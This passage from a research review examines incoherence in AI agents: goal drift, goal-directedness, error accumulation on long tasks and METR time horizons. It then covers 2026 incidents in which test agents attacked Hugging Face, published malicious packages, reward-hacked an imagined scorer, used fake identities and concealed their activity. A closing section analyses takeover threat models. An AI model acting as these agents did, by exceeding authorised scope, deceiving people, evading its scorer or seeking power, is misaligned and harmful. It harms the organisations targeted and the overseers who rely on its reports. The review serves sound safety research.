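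This suggests that much of the drift came from how the agents interpreted their instructions. A human fund manager might also change course after repeated complaints from stakeholders. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show, so an agent that gives way to one may be following a preference it already had from training.

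In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters of profit-seeking it was only slightly slow to sell the polluting stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

To find the cause of the drift, the team altered the record of the profit-seeking phase. Replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length greatly reduced the drift in most cases, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier responses with nonsense, the scores rose with the number of nonsense responses. The agents seemed to copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although the team considers this evidence only suggestive.

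A high drift score can also reflect an agent's failure to carry out an unchanged goal, as when the agent copies nonsense. But when the team asked the models at the end of the hardest test what goal they were pursuing, GPT-4o mini usually named one closer to profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's goal may really have changed, or the model may have inferred its answer from its recent trades.

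Newer models do better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that they largely kept their goals even under pressure, but often drifted when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, which fits the idea that agents copy patterns. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this inherited drift.

Drift can be evidence of a stable preference. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon security or privacy. Violations of instructions tended to increase over time, especially under pressure. An agent that at first follows an insecure instruction and later breaks it has drifted from its assigned goal, but if it does this in every run, it may have a fixed preference for security over obedience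 that it acts on only after enough prompting.

### Ability and willingness

An agent may also fail at a goal because it lacks the ability to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

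Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 14 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. If the model's towers average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

The team estimated each model's abilities by testing it separately on parts of the task. In the tower-building task, the model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement contained random error. Every model took more measurements when it only had to estimate a block's height than when it also had to build something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, but it did not, and it built a poor tower. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude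 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what it was capable of building. The ranking of the models was similar across the four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait. However, all the tasks involved blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

A model can score low without having conflicting goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model that weighs these aims against accuracy may have coherent reasons to take few measurements. Their method also assumes that the model knows how the parts of a task fit together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also notes that consistent failure may reflect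 limited ability, and combines behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal activity. Its agent coped well with changes that did not affect a task's difficulty, but was sensitive to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. The second result is more informative, because an agent firmly directed at its goal should ignore such cues.

### From answers to conduct

Mazeika and colleagues believe that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. When they asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the rankings carry over from one kind of question to another, but not that they influence what a model does when nobody asks it to compare outcomes.

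Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, produce better work when it could lead to an outcome they prefer. They first confirmed that the models' choices were consistent. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing what the prompt had promised.

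| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did better work when the prompt urged them to, but promising an outcome they had ranked highly made no reliable difference. Larger differences in utility did not help either. The models may not have believed the promise, although the harmful outcomes did make their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a motive, and for these tasks their case is strong. A model can learn to give consistent answers about which outcomes are better without learning to work towards them, much as the purchasing agent could rank charities consistently while ordering stock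 for the warehouse.

Inconsistent answers are equally poor evidence that a model has no goal. In Khan's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models whose survey answers changed with the format, yet a model of the same name kept its emissions goal through Arike's longest simulations. An agent can steadily pursue one outcome while having only weak or contradictory preferences about the many others in a survey. The prompt supplied the goals in both Arike's simulation and Everitt's block tasks, so these experiments show how well models keep and pursue an assigned goal. They do not test how steadily a model would pursue a goal acquired in training.

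## How steadily do AI systems act over long tasks?

An agent with true beliefs and a settled goal can still fail at a long task, because it can make a mistake at any step. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand is left with an uncorrected mistake, and its chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

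### What the calculation assumes

Both figures assume that a mistake is equally likely at every step, whatever happened earlier. Suppose instead that the purchasing agent misreads the price list in one of every hundred runs and gets every order in that run wrong, but makes no other mistakes. It still gets 99% of its orders right, but it now completes 99% of its hundred-order runs without a mistake. When mistakes cluster like this, an agent with the same average accuracy has more flawless runs. But the mistakes are harder for the agent to correct, because an agent that has misread the price list will probably check its orders against the same misreading.

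The 90% figure also depends on the agent being able to undo any step. If 10 of the 100 steps are final, such as sending out a lorry that nobody can recall, the agent's chance of success falls to about 83%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to work out how long a task an agent can complete without a mistake. If *p* is its accuracy per step and *s* is the chance of success we want, the number of steps is roughly

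H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22. At 99.9%, the numbers are 693 and 223. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, though a test of single steps would show little improvement.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

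Sinha and colleagues gave the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed, to test execution separately. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired many five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

When the models had to answer without written reasoning, all but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula above, its average accuracy was at most about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

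The models also became less accurate as the task went on. The team checked only whether a model had added the right number to its previous total, so an early mistake did not make every later turn wrong. They then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was entirely correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in it rose.

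The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a language model to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. The agents that drifted from their goals in Arike and colleagues' investment simulation also seemed to copy their past behaviour. Self-conditioning cannot explain why so few runs reached turn 15 without a mistake, since there is nothing to copy before the first mistake. It matters more in tasks where the agent can repair its mistakes but has to keep working with them on record.

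The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. At turn 100, they were as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them to reach the right result rather than to continue a text plausibly. Another is that their context no longer included their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each answer afresh.

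Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a mistake was equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would have made about one in 10,000 steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

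Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to check their previous total at every turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but they then ran out of room for text. Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic mistakes during the checks. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn helped only slightly, although averaging had removed most of the variance from o4-mini's exam answers. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped more, but an agent can work this way only if it won't need the earlier turns later. These results are a reason not to assume a repair rate of nine in ten.

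The experiment does not perfectly isolate action instability. A model that reads 47 as 41 has briefly acquired a false belief, and the score does not distinguish this from a failure to add correctly. The task is also artificial, but the researchers looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks.

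### Knowing the best action and taking another

A model can also work out the best action and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in Google's Gemma 2 models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using the multi-armed bandit problem. The model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can from a row of buttons with unknown average payouts. It has to decide when to press the button that has paid best so far and when to try others that might pay more.

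A standard solution is to give each button a score called an upper confidence bound, commonly in the form

Score = average payout + c × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, n is the number of presses of that button, and c sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. Suppose c is 1 and the model has pressed one button ten times, averaging 0.5, and another once, getting 0.3. The scores are about 0.99 and 1.85, so it should press the second button next. A button it has never pressed gets an unlimited bonus, so it should press that one before either of these.

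The team told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculation picked out the right button 87% of the time. But even when the calculation was correct, the model often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%) instead of the best overall (21%). (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%.)

The model was consistently avoiding new buttons, not making random mistakes, since the best button overall can differ from the best one tried so far only while some button remains untried. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the standard method, so it could evidently act on its information once it had some about every button.

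This counts as action instability if the calculation expressed the model's choice, because the model then failed to carry that choice out. But the researchers had told it to do the calculation, so the model may only have been following instructions, and its button presses may be the better guide to its preferences. In that case, it would have a stable preference for familiar buttons that conflicts with its stated method.

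Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the payouts they earned. After this training, the smallest model tried more of the buttons, and it tried even more when the researchers added a reward for each new one. It also became less likely to repeat the most frequent action in its record. When the record contained few repetitions, it chose that action 35% of the time, down from 70% before training. This supports Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to continue an existing pattern. However, Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, and they call for research on the leading ones.

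### Simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests agents on a longer and more varied task, running a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long runs. According to *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark, Vending-Bench 2 extends the task to a simulated year. *AutoVend* also describes a version called Arena, in which several agents each run a machine and compete with one another.

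These simulations resemble real work more closely than adding numbers does, because a bad order can affect stock and cash long afterwards. This delay also makes failures harder to explain, since a slip, a false belief or a change of goal in month two may not bankrupt the purchasing agent until month eight. As *AutoVend* points out, the final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so some newer evaluations trace gains and losses to particular actions. A declining bank balance is evidence that long runs bring out some fault, but that fault may not be action instability.

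### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how AI agents perform on long tasks on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives agents over a hundred software tasks, usually six times each, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length of time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons refer to how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

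METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to locate the model's limit.

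In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The choice of statistical method had also begun to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that March, its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take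 a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and need some caution. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An agent with a 50% horizon of one week fails half the tasks of that length, so the 80% horizon is more relevant to anyone relying on a single attempt. If agents failed only through fatal slips at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be just under a third of the 50% horizon, as with the 22 and 69 steps above. Real tasks differ in difficulty for reasons other than length, so the actual ratio may be different. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks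 could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

Agents do less well on everyday work inside AI companies. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its coding agents. They now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate.

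Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An agent can fail a real assignment because nobody specified what would count as success, or because it lacks background knowledge that every employee has, so the gap between the two sets of figures does not show that agents act less steadily at work.

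### Repeated runs of the same task

If an agent's actions are unstable, it should succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. An average success rate across tasks cannot show whether this happens. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which it estimates has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

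*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability by repeated-run success, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task *k* times in a row, averaged over all tasks. Suppose GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of tasks, succeeds half the time on another third, and always fails on the rest. Its average success rate is then 50%, and its chance of three successes in a row is (1 + ⅛ + 0) / 3, or 37.5%. An agent with an even chance on every task would have the same average success rate, but its chance of three in a row would be only 12.5%. That agent would gain more from retrying, however. With three attempts, it would solve a task at least once 87.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5.

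On the same assumption, two thirds of GPT-5's failures are on tasks it fails every time. The most likely cause is missing skills or false beliefs, although an agent that slips often enough would also fail a very long task on every attempt.

The tasks with mixed results are better candidates for action instability, but variation can have other causes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* separates randomness in the model and its surroundings from ambiguous instructions and from differences in the agent's plans. An instruction such as "order the usual" is ambiguous, so a purchasing agent may interpret it differently on two days and carry out each interpretation faithfully. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in an agent's results from consistency in its actions and in its use of resources. An agent can have perfectly consistent results because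 it fails every time, or inconsistent actions because it reaches the right result by several equally good routes. Neither pattern necessarily makes it unstable in the sense used here.

### Higher success with more random errors

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is compatible with METR's results, because Hägele's team compared shorter and longer attempts by the same model, while METR's trend is across successive models. A model can do better than its predecessor at every length and still be less consistent on its longer attempts than on its shorter ones.

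Success can also rise while the remaining errors become more random, because error-incoherence is a share of the errors and not a count of them. Suppose an older agent has GPT-5's pattern of results, and a newer one always solves two thirds of the same tasks and solves the rest half the time. If we score each attempt as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the results are:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
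|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | one third | two thirds |
| Tasks it solves half the time | one third | one third |
| Tasks it never solves | one third | none |
| Average success | 50% | 83% |
| Total error | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Variance | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The newer agent fails a third as often as the older one, but its error-incoherence is three times as high, only because the consistent failures have disappeared. Its results vary no more than before.

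Improved success cannot explain all of the hot-mess results. On SWE-bench, Hägele's team found less consistent errors in attempts with more actions, even though these attempts scored about the same as shorter ones. Longer time horizons do not rule out this inconsistency, since an agent can finish more tasks than its predecessor and still be hard to predict in long attempts.

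## Which kinds of incoherence have accompanied harmful actions by AI agents?

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking ability. In each case, at least some of the agents held a false belief about how the test worked, whether a target was real, or whether the task had a legitimate solution. Inconsistent beliefs are much harder to find in the record. The agents that did the most damage kept to their goals through many setbacks.

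### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

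Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not give them the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But their instructions said they would fail if they used anything except the intended flaw, and they concluded from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would check the record of each run. OpenAI's scorer did not, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how that scorer worked. Their belief was false, but they had some reason for it and acted on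 it consistently. If they had known the truth, they would probably have cheated without attacking anyone.

The agents knew they did not have permission to attack Hugging Face. Their reasoning, which METR later read, contradicts an early article in Fortune (2026) that claimed the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". In the 10 to 30 transcripts that METR scanned for this question, no agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

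The agents' beliefs about the imagined scorer are the best candidate for inconsistency. At least 20% of the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions to hide how they had obtained the flag, but they wrote these plans in reasoning that a scorer with the full record could also have read. If they believed that the scorer would read everything, their beliefs conflicted. But they may have believed that it would read only their actions, which would be another false belief but not an inconsistent one. METR suggests that they could have acquired this belief in training, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning.

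### What the agents wanted

METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as trying to help other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents were trying to get a passing score, whereas OpenAI was testing whether they could exploit the flaw. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had sometimes earned rewards in training and had become more common as training went on. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, this looks like bias, or consistent failure, caused by a flawed training objective.

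Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group. This resembles goal drift, since OpenAI had assigned each agent only its own task. But agents that had already seen their flags by illegitimate means expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they thought they had little to lose. One of these agents, which still had a very large budget, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent removed its experiment minutes before submitting because it had estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its result. Both agents weighed possible losses against possible gains, much as expected-utility theory recommends, though at least the first relied on a false belief.

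The agents' ethical objections are better evidence of conflicting preferences. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another, 38148C, vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. This agent was apparently the one that had found exposed Hugging Face credentials and first extracted data from the company's servers. It is hard to see how consistent preferences could rank a polite email request as worse than that break-in. An agent could coherently consider deceiving a person worse than breaking into a computer, but the proposed email wasn't deceptive.

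These objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined the attack.

### Why the agents' mistakes did not stop them

The agents made many mistakes. They raised false alarms, crashed their own runs, accidentally impersonated each other and confidently predicted events that did not happen. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Such mistakes could end an individual run, but other agents often noticed them, warned the rest and took over unfinished work. When the agent that had started the message board was running low on budget, it passed its notes to another agent with the same task, which then coordinated hundreds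 of others.

The attack slowed when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July. METR does not know why, but suspects an external process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. By then, according to OpenAI, the agents had run code in 41 places on Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found no sign that they had discovered a general way to fool the scorer.

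OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board, perhaps because they had more time to find it. Still, more reasoning made a particular kind of misconduct more common in this case, so we should not assume that long reasoning will make an agent's harmful actions random.

### Three Claude models and real targets

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models were connected to it because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the tests.

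All three models began with the same false belief but reacted differently to evidence against it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped. This is close to the experiment of giving an agent a missing fact, and it suggests that the false belief had allowed the attack to continue. The model had still done more before stopping than Anthropic would have wanted.

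Claude Mythos 5 questioned its false belief that it was in a simulation, but then returned to it. The model planned to publish a malicious software package in a public registry, and reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the registry was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The date was correct, but the model took it as proof that someone had staged the environment. When real computers began installing the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted parts of the test. It reasoned poorly, but its final beliefs were consistent with each other.

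Mythos 5 also kept recovering from failed steps, an ability that long plans depend on. To publish the package, it needed an account. The account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. Mythos 5 failed to find a free number, then failed to get money for one, so it found an email provider that did not require a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Mythos 5 then used to reach more of the company's systems.

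The four runs with Claude Opus 4.7 are the hardest to explain by false belief. The model broke into a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic concludes that models which continued after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But its descriptions of the individual runs include this reasoning in only two of the four. In the other two, the model may have made the same assumption without writing it down, which would be another false belief. It may instead have failed to connect what it knew to its decision, which would be fragmentation, or cared more about the flag than about the company, which need not involve incoherence.

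### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows how much an agent's conduct can vary from run to run. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access deliberately switched on and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
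|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took no such action in 34 of its 43 runs. If we treat these runs as repeated tries at one task and score each as acceptable or not, its error-incoherence on Hägele and colleagues' measure is about 0.79, meaning that variance accounts for most of its misconduct.

However, the worst behaviour was sustained and organised. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Variation between runs made it hard to predict which run would go wrong, but the agent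 behaved consistently within that run.

Such variation also doesn't protect anyone when an agent runs many times, because a harmless run doesn't undo what happened in another. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, and the other 34 were harmless. If each run had an independent 21% chance of including such an action, ten runs would include at least one about 90% of the time. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. Even a very low rate can be harmful. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed.

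It is less clear what these agents believed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the task. But agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI describes a "mixed picture" of whether they knew they were acting in the real world. Its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), calls the targets "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open whether the agents thought they were real. The attempt to cover up earlier activity does not prove that they did, since an agent might also try to deceive characters in a simulation.

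AISI has not identified any real-world harm from these actions. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small.

### Gaps in the evidence

These cases are few, and they are unrepresentative because all three investigations were searches for agents that had reached real systems. An agent that contradicted itself and abandoned its plan after three steps would probably have harmed nobody and attracted no attention. The cases show that agents can do harm without any obvious conflict in their beliefs, but not how often incoherence prevents harm. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

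Much of the evidence comes from the organisations responsible for the tests. Anthropic analysed its own models and judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic and AISI both announced plans for METR to review their findings. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more independent, but OpenAI could redact the report and limited it to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that the model had been deceptive.

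An agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted. When Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was simulated, it may have believed this, or it may have been justifying something it would have done anyway. Researchers could test this by rerunning the task with clear evidence that the targets were real. They cannot easily run this test on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers.

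None of the reports shows that an agent attempted a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought credentials and control of computers, and METR found a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66 of the 100 agents it classified. But the reports suggest that the agents pursued these instrumental goals mainly to pass the test, and some agents willingly ended their own runs to help others pass. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that question was outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI.

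## Which kind of incoherence would block a strategic takeover?

A strategic takeover is a deliberate attempt to gain lasting control over people or institutions, through a plan of many steps that others would resist. An AI agent can break into a company's servers without attempting this, as agents did in July 2026. Incoherence would prevent a strategic takeover only if it affected something the plan needs.

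### What a takeover requires

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the kind of system that could make a serious attempt at takeover. It has *advanced capability*, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in *agentic planning*, using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has *strategic awareness*, meaning that its model predicts reasonably well what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

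This is much less than decision theory requires of a coherent agent. Carlsmith's system need not maximise expected utility or plan all the time, and its objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in every circumstance. His conditions for expecting power-seeking are also modest. A system will tend to seek power in a given situation if it is planning there in pursuit of an objective its designers did not intend, power would promote that objective, and its model of the world allows it to recognise this. He lists this prediction among the places where his argument is most likely to mislead, because a system might plan only in a weak sense that does not support the prediction.

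Carlsmith's test covers a single situation, but a takeover has to continue through many, against opposition. The agent therefore has to combine what it knows about power and about its opponents when it plans. Its goals have to favour gaining power for as long as the plan lasts, and it has to act reliably enough that its mistakes do not end the plan.

A system that lacks any of these can still do harm. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of the two towns it should serve during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not try to acquire more computing power or resist correction, so its operators can repair it.

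### Beliefs that the plan has to combine

Most contradictions in a system's beliefs, like the purchasing agent's inconsistent probabilities about deliveries, would not affect a takeover. A contradiction matters only if resolving it would change a step in the plan.

The agent would find it harder to manage without knowledge of itself, its opponents and its own plan. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument and adds the precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The agent also has to understand that people could switch it off and probably would if they noticed what it was doing, and it has to keep track of which steps of its plan it has completed.

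To carry out a strategic takeover, a system would have to use what it knows about the effects of its actions when it plans. According to Carlsmith, a strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people turning it off, and it would use the same model of the world to make plans. A chatbot with fragmented beliefs might answer a question about this correctly in one conversation and ignore the answer while planning in another. The effect of fragmentation would depend on which connection was missing. An agent that never connected power with its goals would not attempt a takeover, while one that made that connection but forgot about its opponents might try and get caught, perhaps after doing serious damage.

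Carlsmith considers a system of the first kind, which plans in pursuit of a bad objective but never considers plans that involve seeking power. He thinks training might produce one, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see. But he calls this "a delicate dance", because the system would have to overlook the usefulness of power every time, even though that usefulness followed clearly from its own model of the world. People rarely consider murder, but murder would rarely serve their goals, and he expects they would consider it more often if it regularly did. Fragmentation is therefore a safeguard only if it is dependable. If, in 99 plans out of 100, an agent failed to notice that power would help, a company running thousands of copies would still have some that noticed.

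Reasoning and written notes can also bring fragments of belief together. David Lewis had contradictory beliefs about a street and a railway in Princeton, but he could have written down which way each ran on one sheet of paper before a journey that used both. An agent only has to do this for the facts its plan uses, and can leave its other contradictions unresolved.

The combining can even happen across separate systems. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the programs has the goal of raising earnings legally and ethically, but together they plan for it. An inspector who examined each program separately would find only parts of that planning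 process.

### Goals that change every day

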